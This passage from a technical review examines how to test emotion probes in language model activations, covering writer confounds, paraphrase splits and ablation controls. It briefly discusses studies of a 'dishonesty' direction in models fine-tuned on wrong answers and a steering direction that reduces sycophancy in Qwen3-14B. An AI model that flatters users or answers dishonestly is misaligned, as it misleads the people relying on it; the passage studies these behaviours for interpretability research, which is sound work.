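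The writer-specific part may come from differences other than writing style. Gemini's stories come from an existing public corpus, so their prompts or topics may differ from those of the other two sets. Xing and colleagues generated both Qwen sets with the same protocol, so that comparison is the best controlled. But the writers also differ in how clearly they convey the emotions. In a side experiment, Xing and colleagues kept only the stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL could name. The table shows how many of the 1,200 stories remained for the emotion Qwen3-VL recognized least often, and how well the two main axes of each full set match human ratings of pleasantness (valence) and arousal.

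| Writer | Stories recognized, worst emotion | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 622 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Max | 188 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Qwen3-VL did worst on its own stories, so a model's own writing isn't necessarily the easiest for it to interpret. The correlations are averages over the three models, whose results again agree closely for each writer. But they are based on only six emotions, and they depend as much on which stories are included as on who wrote them. With only the recognized stories, the arousal correlation rose to about 0.8 for Qwen3-Max's set and fell to about 0.6 for Qwen3-VL's.

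### Agreement between models that read the same stories

The near-perfect agreement between the three models could come from the writer's habits rather than a shared representation of emotion, because all three were given the same stories. If every grief story mentions coffee going cold, for example, that detail could produce the same pattern in each model.

The replication of the Claude study on Gemma shares this limitation, because Claude wrote those stories too. Hollowell therefore limits the geometric findings to emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction". Keeping Claude as the writer made sense, because if each model had processed its own stories, a difference between their emotion directions could have come from either the writing or the models.

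A crossed design avoids this trade-off. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions. Each model then read both sets. At every layer, the researchers correlated the first principal component of the emotion directions with human ratings of valence, and the second with ratings of arousal. The table gives the best layer in each case.

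| Model that read the stories | Valence, Apertus stories | Valence, Gemma stories | Arousal, Apertus stories | Arousal, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The valence result holds with either writer, but arousal is about twice as strong with Gemma's stories. Both models show this difference, so it can't be because each model represents its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and include more bodily signs of arousal, but they haven't tested this.

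The best-layer scores also understate the writer's effect on valence. At layer 12 of Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation was 0.06 with Apertus's stories and 0.77 with Gemma's own. A researcher who had chosen that layer in advance would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model wrote the stories.

The arousal result has other possible explanations. Apertus's stories are longer, averaging about 215 words against 144. Arousal might also lie along the third component in one set and the second in the other, in which case the writer would have changed the order of the axes without weakening arousal. Nine stories per emotion is also a very small sample. In the study of opposites by Scherbakov and colleagues, two directions made from eight stories per side had a similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With nine stories, an emotion can cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so the topics don't cancel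 as they do in the Claude design. Analyzing 171 emotions together averages out some of this noise, but individual directions must be unreliable.

### Training on one writer and testing on another

Scherbakov and colleagues measured how a frozen probe scores on stories by a new writer, which none of these comparisons between directions does. They tested 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts chosen for their relevance to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v4-flash, wrote the stories in five languages and ten genres. For each pair of stories, the model first invented a setup and then wrote one story for each concept from it, which keeps the circumstances similar.

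| Absent from training | Median AUROC on the absent group |
|---|---|
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 |
| One language | 0.997–0.999 |
| One of the two writers | 0.993–0.998 |

The ranges cover three probed models. Directions made from one writer's stories separated the other writer's stories almost perfectly, so the directions can't depend mainly on habits peculiar to one writer.

The result doesn't directly apply to emotions. Telling compassion from cruelty is much easier than telling fear from anxiety, and scores this close to 1 make a confound hard to detect. Both writers also worked from the same one-sentence description of each contrast. The description for reward hacking has one agent working earnestly toward a goal while another exploits the reward system for credit. Two writers who follow that sentence will produce similar plots, and a direction that detects the plot will transfer between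 their stories.

A test for emotions needs more writers and a complete crossing of writer, emotion and topic. With four writers, ten emotions, 25 topics and three stories for each combination, it takes 3,000 stories. The steps are:

1. Choose writers that differ. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell four sizes of the same Qwen model apart only 59.8% of the time, so holding out a sibling of a training writer is a weak test. At least one writer should be human.
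2. Give every writer the same emotions, topics and length limit, and collect equally many stories for each combination.
3. Replace unusable stories instead of just deleting them. Barenholtz had to discard 493 of 1,300 texts, nearly all for naming an emotion, which left between 41 and 91 stories per emotion. If some writers break the rule more often than others, deletion ruins the balance.
4. Have people who don't know the intended labels identify the emotion in a sample from each writer.
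5. Set aside one writer and five topics. Train the probe on two of the three stories for every remaining combination, which makes 1,200 stories. If the set includes rewordings of a story, keep them on the same side as the original.
6. Choose the layer and the penalty strength using only the training stories, by leaving out one of the three training writers at a time.
7. Freeze the probe and compute the AUROC for each emotion within each group of test stories below.
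8. Repeat with each writer held out in turn, and with different topics.

| Test stories | Number | What is new to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training writers, training topics | 600 | Only the stories |
| Training writers, new topics | 450 | Topics |
| New writer, training topics | 600 | Writer |
| New writer, new topics | 150 | Both |

The four groups separate the effect of a new topic from that of a new writer. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.96, 0.95, 0.84 and 0.83. Changing the topic then lowers the AUROC by about 0.01 and changing the writer lowers it by 0.12, so the new writer accounts for most of the drop. Testing only on the last group would have shown the drop without showing which change caused it.

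A drop of 0.12 could mean that the probe relied on its training writers' habits, or that the new writer's stories convey the emotions less clearly, as Qwen3-VL's apparently did. Refitting the probe on some of the new writer's stories helps to distinguish these explanations, as it does with a new dataset. If the refitted probe also scores about 0.84, and the human readers also had trouble identifying the emotions, the stories are the more likely cause.

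Two controls from earlier sections also apply here. A text-only classifier, trained and tested on the same split, measures how well shared vocabulary alone predicts the emotion labels of a new writer's stories. For the null, the researcher shuffles the emotion labels among stories that share a writer and topic, then repeats every step starting with the choice of layer.

The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of writers. If the AUROCs for four held-out writers are 0.93, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.78, their mean is 0.89 with a standard error of nearly 0.04, however many stories each writer wrote. The low score is also worth reporting separately, because the probe may fail on other writers like that one.

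Even a probe that does well on every held-out writer may have learned a convention that all the writers share. Language models train on much of the same fiction, and if all four writers give frightened characters a racing heart, the "fear" direction can represent racing hearts and still pass the held-out-writer test. Keeman's transfer from crowdworkers' accounts to vignettes helps because people wrote both sets of texts, although genre and length changed along with the writer. A sharper test would use human-written fear stories without bodily symptoms, and human-written calm stories in which someone's heart races after a run.

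## Splitting the data by paraphrase

Stories by a new writer differ from the training stories in events, details and phrasing, so a lower score on them doesn't show which of these the probe relied on. A paraphrase keeps the events and the emotion and changes only the wording. Researchers can use paraphrases in two kinds of split, which test for different problems.

In a grouped split, all wordings of an original text go to the same side. In the earlier example of 100 texts in four wordings each, with ten emotions, the researcher assigns 80 originals to training and 20 to testing, along with their rewordings. This makes 320 training texts and 80 test texts. A probe that only recognizes rewordings of training texts could reach 99% on a random split, but here it scores 10%, which is chance, because no test text has another wording in training.

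In an original-to-reworded split, the researcher trains the probe on the original wordings of the 80 texts and tests it on rewordings of the other 20. This shows whether the probe depends on phrasing. Suppose frightened narrators in the dataset often write "my heart was pounding". A probe that detects this phrase can do well on the grouped split, because the unseen originals contain the phrase too. It fails on rewordings that use "I could feel my pulse in my throat" instead.

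The second split needs a comparison score from the same 20 texts in their original wording:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{unseen originals}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{rewordings of the same texts}}$$

Comparing the rewordings with the training texts instead would mix the effect of new wording with the effect of new texts.

A group sometimes has to be wider than one text and its paraphrases. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* holds out one of eight kinds of setting at a time, such as companies or laboratories, along with all narrative variants of the scenarios in that setting. It also probes the Chinese and English versions in separate runs, so that no probe trains on a translation of a test scenario. Even without paraphrasing, short or formulaic answers can produce near-identical activations. Such activations inflated the control score in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations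 after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, which solved the problem by keeping each cluster of duplicates in a single fold.

### Paraphrases and emotional rewrites

An emotional rewrite changes the emotion of a text but keeps its content. For example, Reichman and colleagues used neutral sentences reworded to express various emotions.

| | Content | Emotion | Wording | Tests whether the probe relies on |
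|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same | Same | Changed | Phrasing |
| Emotional rewrite | Same | Changed | Changed | Content, such as topic |

Paraphrases and rewrites both need a grouped split, which keeps all versions of a text on the same side of the train/test divide. On a random split, if the probe matches a test text to a version it was trained on, its score rises for paraphrases, which share a label, and falls for rewrites, which don't.

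Keeping the content fixed while changing the emotion is difficult. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) used language models to rewrite math and science problems in six emotions without changing the quantities. In one problem, a company takes its employees on a tour of an ancient site. In the "fear" version, the site is abandoned and the people are trapped on the tour. The arithmetic is the same, but the situation is more dangerous, so this rewrite, like the Tylenol doses, can't separate fear from danger.

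### The closest emotion studies

A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no emotion-probe study that used either split. Tak and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they varied the prompt around each emotional text but kept the wording of the text the same. The probes gave consistent results across the prompts.

In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases for training instead of testing. They wrote one short story for each of nine classes, such as joy, fear and neutral, and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. For each class, they averaged the last-token activations of Qwen3-4B over the 50 paraphrases. They then used the first principal component of the nine averages as a direction for valence, or pleasantness. With no further training, this direction separated positive from negative movie reviews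 with an AUROC of 0.74 when each story had one paraphrase, 0.83 with 15 and about the same with 50.

Averaging over paraphrases removes much of the effect of any one wording, which probably explains the rise from 0.74 to 0.83. But all 50 "fear" texts are about footsteps behind someone walking home at night, so their average still represents that scene as much as the emotion. The movie reviews contain no such scene, so the transfer to them is evidence that the valence direction represents something more general, though this could still be pleasant and unpleasant vocabulary.

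Radwan and colleagues also made a larger change to the training wording by translating the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Qwen3-4B's direction then separated the English reviews no better than chance. They attribute this to the model's bias toward English, and a multilingual model did not have the problem. Even so, a direction can hold up across 50 English paraphrases and still depend heavily on the language of the texts.

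For each of 900 problems, the *TEMPER* data contain six emotional versions, six versions in which the same rewriting models removed the emotion again, and one non-emotional paraphrase by DeepSeek-V3. For each of four models, Dokme and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over all tokens. They measured how far each version had moved from the original and trained a probe to tell the four kinds of text apart. The table gives averages over the four models. F1 combines the share of a class that the probe finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right.

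| Version | Cosine distance from the original | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.722 |
| Paraphrase | 0.036 | 0.888 |
| Emotion removed | 0.069 | 0.807 |
| Emotional | 0.19–0.26, depending on the emotion | 0.998 |

The same models wrote the emotional versions and the versions with the emotion removed, so the models' general style can't explain why the probe separates the two so well, but vocabulary might. The "disgust" version of one problem describes driving times as "disgusting" and "revolting", and a classifier that only counts how often each word appears would easily identify it.

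Dokme and colleagues also conclude from the distances that rewording alone doesn't explain the large shift in the emotional versions. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the paraphrases change little. In one example, the paraphrase keeps all 46 words of the original and adds 11, such as "steadily" and "exactly". For the emotional versions, the researchers chose the candidate least similar to the original, although the candidates differed only slightly in similarity. The versions with the emotion removed are a better control because they often restructure the sentences. Their distance is about a third of that for the emotional versions.

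### Prefixes on right and wrong answers

Researchers have tested probes for correctness and dishonesty on reworded texts, with very different results. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right from wrong answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. For the rewording test on Qwen2-7B, they used each answer unchanged and with four different openings: "The answer is:", "To be precise," "In other words," and "Simply put,". A probe trained on unchanged answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to other questions.

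They attribute this 7.2% drop from 0.998 to features specific to the paraphrases, but nearly all of it comes from the questions being new. The 0.998 is the score on the training answers, which any flexible probe can fit almost perfectly. On unchanged answers to unseen questions, similar probes for the same model scored between 0.91 and 0.94 elsewhere in the paper, so the prefixes lowered the score very little, if at all.

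That result is good, but the test is easy because a prefix leaves every word of the answer in place, including the last token, whose activation the probe uses. If wrong answers contained the word "always" more often than right ones, a probe that detected only "always" would pass too. The prefixes are also the same for right and wrong answers, so if a prefix shifts every score by the same amount, the AUROC within that prefix can't change.

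Cho and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing variances in a low-dimensional subspace of the activations. The variance between right and wrong answers was 17 times the variance among the five forms of one answer. But they chose that subspace because it separates right from wrong answers well, so a high ratio was likely from the start.

Their own transfer results show that the prefixes are an easy test. When they trained a Qwen2-7B probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on three other question sets, the average AUROC was only 0.66, even though the probe had handled "Simply put" without difficulty.

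### Reworded questions and a dishonesty direction

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* uses much stronger rewordings. For each of five models, the paper fine-tunes one copy on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible wrong answers. A probe then classifies activations as coming from the "honest" or the "dishonest" copy. At the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every model. Keeping all examples of a question in the same fold lowered the scores by at most 0.02.

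The paper then scores the direction on 106 held-out questions reworded in three ways.

| Model | Words replaced | Sentence restructured | Translated and translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Gemma-2-2B (three runs) | 0.550–0.570 | 0.550–0.568 | 0.551–0.571 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

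If each question supplied one activation from each copy, the standard error near chance is about 0.04, so only Llama's scores are at least two standard errors above 0.5. The paper concludes that the direction depends largely on the wording of the training questions.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects such as biology and physics. Those questions share far less wording with the training questions than paraphrases do, so a direction tied to phrasing should have failed on them too.

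The three rewordings also lowered the scores by almost the same amount. Within each model, the scores differ by less than 0.02, even though replacing a few words usually changes a sentence less than restructuring it does. This suggests that the drops in all three tests share a cause.

Fine-tuning is one possible cause. The paper acknowledges that the copies in the rewording test may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. This could matter a great deal, since fine-tuning leaves a strong trace of its own. Even with the duplicates grouped, the control probe for two copies fine-tuned on unrelated data still scored 0.99 to 1.00. A direction fitted to one pair of copies may therefore not work on another pair.

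The paper doesn't report a score for the same 106 questions in their original wording, from the same copies, so the drop can't count as a measurement of dependence on phrasing. A score near 1 would show that the rewording caused the drop, while a score near 0.55 would show that the direction already failed on these questions before they were reworded.

| | Correctness | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
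| Reworded part | Answers | Questions |
| Change | Fixed prefix | New words, new sentence structure or back-translation |
| Original words kept | All | Only some |
| AUROC on rewordings | 0.926 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Same texts, original wording | About 0.91–0.94, from similar probes | Not reported |

Neither result predicts how an emotion probe would perform. A keyword detector could also pass the test that the correctness probe passed, and the dishonesty direction may have failed for reasons unrelated to wording.

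### What can go wrong with a paraphrase

A paraphraser can weaken the emotion in a text. "Passing of my mother" might become "a death in the family", which is accurate but less personal. In the simplified model with two emotions three standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.98, but it falls to 0.93 if the paraphrases bring the emotions 30% closer together, even though the probe's direction is exactly right.

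Readers should therefore rate the emotion and its intensity in both the original and the paraphrase, without knowing which is which. Intensity matters because a paraphrase can turn a terrified narrator into a nervous one while the text still counts as "fear". The original needs a rating too because readers often disagree with its label.

Models are cheaper raters than people, but they can overestimate how well a text conveys the intended emotion. For the emotional versions in *TEMPER*, human readers named the intended emotion 86.9% of the time, a language model 89.3% and an emotion classifier 99.3%. People recognized anger only 55% of the time, mostly because they confused it with disgust. The classifier had also guided the training of most of the rewriting models, so it was partly rating texts from models trained to score well on it. The human figure is more trustworthy, although Dokme and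 colleagues treat the classifier's agreement with the intended labels as validation.

A paraphraser can also add emotion words, which makes the test too easy. One supposedly non-emotional paraphrase in *TEMPER* has a player who "unfortunately" loses points. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a benchmark of short scenes, has a useful check that rejects any sentence containing a word from a general banned list or from a list for the specific emotion, such as "cheers" for joy or "sobs" for sadness. The check matches whole words, so "sobbing" gets through unless the list also includes it. For paraphrases, the researcher should count only listed words that the original lacks, since the original may contain "sobs" too.

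The third risk is that the paraphraser imposes its own style. A probe can recognize such a style in the activations, as the F1 of 0.888 for DeepSeek's paraphrases shows. As with story writers, the harmful habits are those that vary with the emotion. Using several paraphrasers reveals them.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, paraphrased science questions, always using a model from a different family than the one being tested. The study measured answers, not activations, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on the paraphrased questions. Automatic checks required each paraphrase to differ from the original and be at least 60% as long, but they did not compare meanings. Manual inspection found paraphrases that had added or dropped information, so part of the drop may come from changes in meaning.

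Word overlap measures how much a paraphrase really changes. If $W_o$ and $W_p$ are the sets of words in the original and the paraphrase, leaving out function words such as "the", the overlap is

$$\frac{|W_o\cap W_p|}{|W_o|}$$

Every "Simply put" answer scores 1, as does the *TEMPER* paraphrase with 11 inserted words. Low overlap is desirable only if the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Radwan and colleagues required a minimum distance between each paraphrase and its story but set no maximum, so their filter could not exclude a paraphrase that described a different scene.

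The handling of failed paraphrases also affects the results. When a paraphrase failed three retries, Navarro Carranza used the original question instead, which makes the measured drop smaller than the true one. If a fifth of the test questions are unchanged, a true drop of 10 points is measured as 8. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies how language models set priorities, excludes a paraphrase if either of two judges rejects it, then compares each accepted paraphrase only with its own original. The paper found no reliable change in the models' choices but limits this conclusion to the rewordings it tested.

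### A split for ten emotions

The ten-emotion dataset of Bollepally and colleagues would suit such a test, since it has 400 short descriptions per emotion. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Look for near-duplicates among the 4,000 descriptions and group them. Then assign 320 per emotion to training and 80 to testing, keeping each group on one side. This comes before any paraphrasing.
2. Have two language models from different families and a group of people each reword the 800 test descriptions, which gives 2,400 paraphrases. The instructions are to keep the events and the strength of the emotion but change the words and the sentence structure.
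3. Have other readers rate the emotion and its intensity in all versions, and check for added emotion words. If a paraphrase fails, leave out its original when scoring that paraphraser.
4. Train the probe on the 3,200 original training descriptions, and choose the layer and the penalty strength by cross-validation among them.
5. Freeze the probe and compute its AUROC on the unseen originals and on each paraphraser's versions separately.
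6. Score a word-count classifier on the same texts. If it does as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, the paraphrases are too similar to the originals to test much.
7. Have the two language models reword the training descriptions as well. Refit the probe on one model's versions and test it on the other model's versions of the test descriptions, so that it can't benefit from the habits of a single paraphraser.

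To estimate the uncertainty in $\Delta$, the researcher should resample the 800 test descriptions with all their versions attached.

The refitted probe and the readers' ratings help to explain a change in the score. The AUROCs in this table are invented.

| Unseen originals | Paraphrases, frozen probe | Paraphrases, refitted probe | Readers' ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | Unchanged | Little dependence on phrasing |
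| 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Unchanged | The probe relied on the original phrasing |
| 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Weaker | The paraphrases weakened the emotion |
| 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | Stronger | The paraphrases made the emotion more explicit |

Even in the first row, the probe may be detecting events, such as the death in "Passing of my mother", which every faithful paraphrase keeps. A rewrite that changes the emotion but keeps the event can test for this. For example, the mother still dies, but the narrator is grateful that a long and painful illness is over. A probe that detects the emotion should give "grateful" a higher score than "devastated", while a probe that detects bereavement would still score "devastated" higher.

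## Removing emotion directions and comparing with random ones

A probe that transfers to new topics, writers and wordings has found a signal in the model's activations for the emotion, or for something that closely accompanies it. But the model may not use that signal to produce its output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that an activity's "blissful" and "hostile" scores predicted the model's preference for it about equally well at every layer they tested. However, adding the corresponding directions to the activations strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers.

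Removing a direction that a probe can read sometimes has little effect on the model's output. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tested three empathy directions in each of three open models, removing each direction at every layer. Eight of the nine removals changed an automated empathy score by 0.20 points or less compared with removing random directions.

Text-only baselines can't help with this question. Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word vectors, which reproduce much of the decoding evidence for emotions, have no bearing on steering results.

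### Adding a direction and taking it out

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. If $v$ is a direction of length one, $h$ is a token's activation and $\eta$ sets the strength, the model continues with

$$h'=h\pm\eta\lVert h\rVert v$$

Removal, also called ablation, subtracts whatever the activation already contains along the direction:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Afterwards $h'\cdot v=0$ for every token, so a probe along $v$ would give all texts the same score. To remove several directions at once, researchers collect perpendicular unit vectors that span them in the columns of a matrix $Q$ and compute

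$$h'=h-\beta\,QQ^\top h$$

where $\beta=1$ removes the whole component and a smaller $\beta$ removes part of it.

Steering shows that the output responds to a direction, though perhaps only at values that never occur in normal use. Removing the direction tests whether the output depends on the values that normally occur along it, but the output may not change if the model also stores the same signal elsewhere.

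Removing a direction can show whether a model uses it only if the outcome measured is the model's own output. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built a pleasantness direction from short texts for nine emotion categories and removed it at every layer of three models. Accuracy at classifying sentences from movie reviews fell by 5.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 for Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 for Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by less than a point on average. But the classifications came from a logistic regression that Radwan had trained on the unaltered activations. Removing a direction this probe uses will lower its accuracy whether or not the model also uses that direction. Radwan's steering results support this concern. Adding the direction changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen models, where removal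 had lowered the probe's accuracy most.

### Eight emotions and the sentiment of tweets

Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the model's own answers. Their November 2026 study covered two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed difference-of-means directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from 7,417 labeled Reddit comments in the GoEmotions dataset. These eight directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions.

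The researchers then asked each model whether a text was positive or negative and took the more probable of the two words as its answer. They did this with the emotion directions intact and with them removed, on 600 tweets from the TweetEval benchmark and on sentences from SST-2, a set of movie reviews.

Fully removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy on the tweets by 9.33 points for the 0.5B model and 9.67 for the 3B model. Removing random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. This comparison is unfair because removing the emotion subspace changes the activations much more. In the 0.5B model, whose activations have 896 dimensions, a random seven-dimensional subspace holds on average $7/896=0.78\%$ of an activation's squared length. The emotion subspace held 4.66% there and 8.10% in the 3B model.

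Khan and colleagues chose a separate $\beta$ for each text so that partially removing the emotion subspace changed the activations as much as fully removing a random one. They repeated this with 50 random subspaces per model. The excess loss is the accuracy lost by removing the emotion subspace minus the accuracy lost by removing the random one.

| Texts | Model | Loss from full removal (points) | Excess loss at matched size (points) | Corrected $p$ |
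|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval | 0.5B | 9.33 | 2.39 | 0.002 |
| TweetEval | 3B | 9.67 | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| SST-2 | 0.5B | 1.50 | 0.66 | 0.298 |
| SST-2 | 3B | 4.17 | 0.57 | 0.110 |

The $p$-values are Holm-corrected for eight comparisons: these four and four more using directions from which the researchers had removed variation found in neutral text. The results for those directions were again significant on TweetEval but not on SST-2. The two loss columns for SST-2 come from different sets of 600 sentences, so they can't be compared directly.

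The effects at matched size are small. An excess loss of 2.39 points amounts to about 14 of the 600 tweets, and 1.10 points to fewer than seven. The evidence for the 3B model is also borderline, because confidence intervals that cover all eight comparisons together include zero. The researchers had inspected these tweets in earlier work and call the analysis exploratory.

The effects are small partly because the matched test removes only a fraction $\beta$ of the emotion component. The squared size of the change grows with $\beta^2$, so matching the average sizes takes a $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{0.77/4.66}\approx0.41$ in the 0.5B model and $\sqrt{0.35/8.10}\approx0.21$ in the 3B model. This leaves most of the component in place, including roughly four fifths of it in the larger model. Removing the whole component would avoid this problem but lose the fair comparison, because full removal has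 no control of equal size.

Even a large excess loss wouldn't show that the models use emotions to judge sentiment. Khan and colleagues also computed a difference-of-means direction for sentiment from labeled tweets. The emotion subspace contained 59% of this direction's squared length in the 0.5B model and 57% in the 3B model, compared with about 1% or less for random subspaces. Removing the emotion subspace therefore removes over half of the sentiment direction, so a model that distinguished only good from bad, and not fear from sadness, could lose accuracy in the same way. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism". A more specific test would first take the sentiment direction out of the emotion subspace and then remove only what is left.

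Their steering results also suggest that the directions capture general sentiment. They combined the eight emotion directions into one pleasantness direction by subtracting the average of the four negative directions from the average of the four positive ones. They then measured how far steering moved the sentiment margin, the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". The figures below are for tweets, using a steering vector 5% as long as each activation.

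| Direction | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random, median of 50 | 0.057 | 0.136 |
| Random, largest of 50 | 0.187 | 0.590 |
| Pleasantness, raw | 0.112 | 0.276 |
| Pleasantness, neutral variation removed | 0.393 | 1.214 |
| Sentiment, from labeled tweets | 0.398 | 1.305 |

The raw direction did worse than the most effective random one. In both models, a single component accounted for over 99% of the variance in neutral text, and the raw emotion directions evidently contained much of it. Without that component, the pleasantness direction had nearly the same effect as the sentiment direction.

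### Useful features and a layer chosen in advance

Khan and colleagues also tested whether emotion scores could correct the models' mistakes. They compared logistic regressions trained on the margin plus the eight emotion scores with regressions trained on the margin alone. On TweetEval, adding the emotion scores raised accuracy by 6.26 points for the 0.5B model and 1.55 for the 3B model. These gains aren't evidence that the models use the emotion information. If anything, they suggest that the smaller model's activations contained sentiment information that didn't reach its answers.

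The benefit mostly failed to transfer. The researchers applied the finished classifiers, without retraining, to 20,000 Amazon reviews.

| Trained on | Model | Margin only | Margin and emotion scores | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.5B | 92.05% | 93.63% | +1.58 |
| SST-2 | 3B | 95.86% | 95.90% | +0.04 |
| TweetEval | 0.5B | 92.13% | 92.65% | +0.52 |
| TweetEval | 3B | 95.78% | 95.48% | −0.30 |

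For the 3B model, the emotion scores made no clear difference in one case and lowered accuracy in the other. The model's own margin already contained nearly all the useful information.

The researchers used EmpatheticDialogues, the source of the ten-emotion texts, both to choose the layer and to score the directions, so those scores aren't an independent test. For each candidate layer, they computed AUROCs on held-out GoEmotions comments and on 490 EmpatheticDialogues texts, and used the lower of the two datasets' results in their selection score. They chose layer 14 for the 0.5B model and layer 18 for the 3B model. Because of this selection, the EmpatheticDialogues scores at those layers are probably somewhat too high. The researchers didn't use sentiment labels to choose the layer, so the choice doesn't bias the removal results in the same way.

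### What a random direction leaves out

The usual control for removing emotion directions is removing random subspaces of the same dimension. When Xing and colleagues removed the span of their six emotion directions, emotion recognition became less accurate but did not disappear. Removing random subspaces left it almost unchanged. Such a difference rules out only the possibility that removing any subspace of that dimension would do the same damage.

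There are stricter alternatives. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, builds two of them for a study of how models explain their answers:

| Comparison direction | How to make it | What beating it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw from all directions equally | Any change of this size has the effect | The effect comes from disturbing directions along which activations vary a lot |
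| Covariance-matched | Draw at random with the same pattern of variances and correlations as the activations | Any typical direction of variation has the effect | The effect comes from the texts or the fitting method |
| Shuffled-label | Shuffle the labels and refit the direction on the same activations | Any direction fitted to these texts has the effect | The effect comes from a property that goes with the real labels |

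The shuffled-label direction has the same blind spot as the shuffled-label null for probe accuracy.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows how much the choice can matter. Each model answered multiple-choice questions that began by saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made Llama-3.2-3B pick that option 63.8 percentage points more often. Each model then explained its answer. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions for which option the cue had named, removed them at the point where the model gives its answer, and measured how the start of the explanation changed.

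The directions reconstructed the cue's effect on unseen activations with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Removing them changed the model's next-word probabilities by only 0.28% as much as changing the cue would have. This tiny effect was reliably larger than the effect of removing covariance-matched directions, but directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of it. With only the covariance-matched control, the result would have looked specific to the cue.

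Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each removal changed the activations, since removing directions of equal length can have effects of very different sizes. Removing the shuffled-label directions typically changed the activations 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as removing the cue directions, so the size of the change doesn't explain the shuffled-label directions' success. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, a related intervention beat both controls, but the cue directions had changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled-label ones and twelve times as much as the covariance-matched ones, so the result is hard to interpret.

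A covariance-matched null could be almost useless in the models that Khan and colleagues studied. In the 0.5B model, one component had 99.74% of the variance for neutral text. With that much variance in one component, about nine in ten covariance-matched draws would have an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with it, so 50 draws would mostly test the same direction.

### When the shuffled direction contains the real one

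A shuffled-label direction can also be too similar to the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this for a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They computed it from 128 pairs of contrasting texts. For the null, they flipped the labels within each pair at random, then averaged the differences $d_i$ with random signs $\epsilon_i$:

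$$v_{\text{shuf}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i d_i$$

Suppose each difference is $\delta u$, the real effect along a direction $u$, plus noise. The random signs don't cancel exactly, so averaging $n$ differences leaves a remnant of the real effect, with a typical size of $\delta/\sqrt n$. The noise shrinks at the same rate, and rescaling the result to the standard length enlarges both equally, so using more pairs doesn't make the remnant smaller relative to the noise.

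Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction so that each shifted the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real direction moved the behavior score by 4.23.

| 320 comparison directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat 4.23 | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
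| Random within the eight main components | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Labels flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The four directions that beat the real one were close copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The real direction narrowly missed the study's strict threshold against the flipped-label null (corrected $p=0.016$, with 0.01 required), so this miss is only weak evidence that the effect is unrelated to sycophancy. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the $p$-value.

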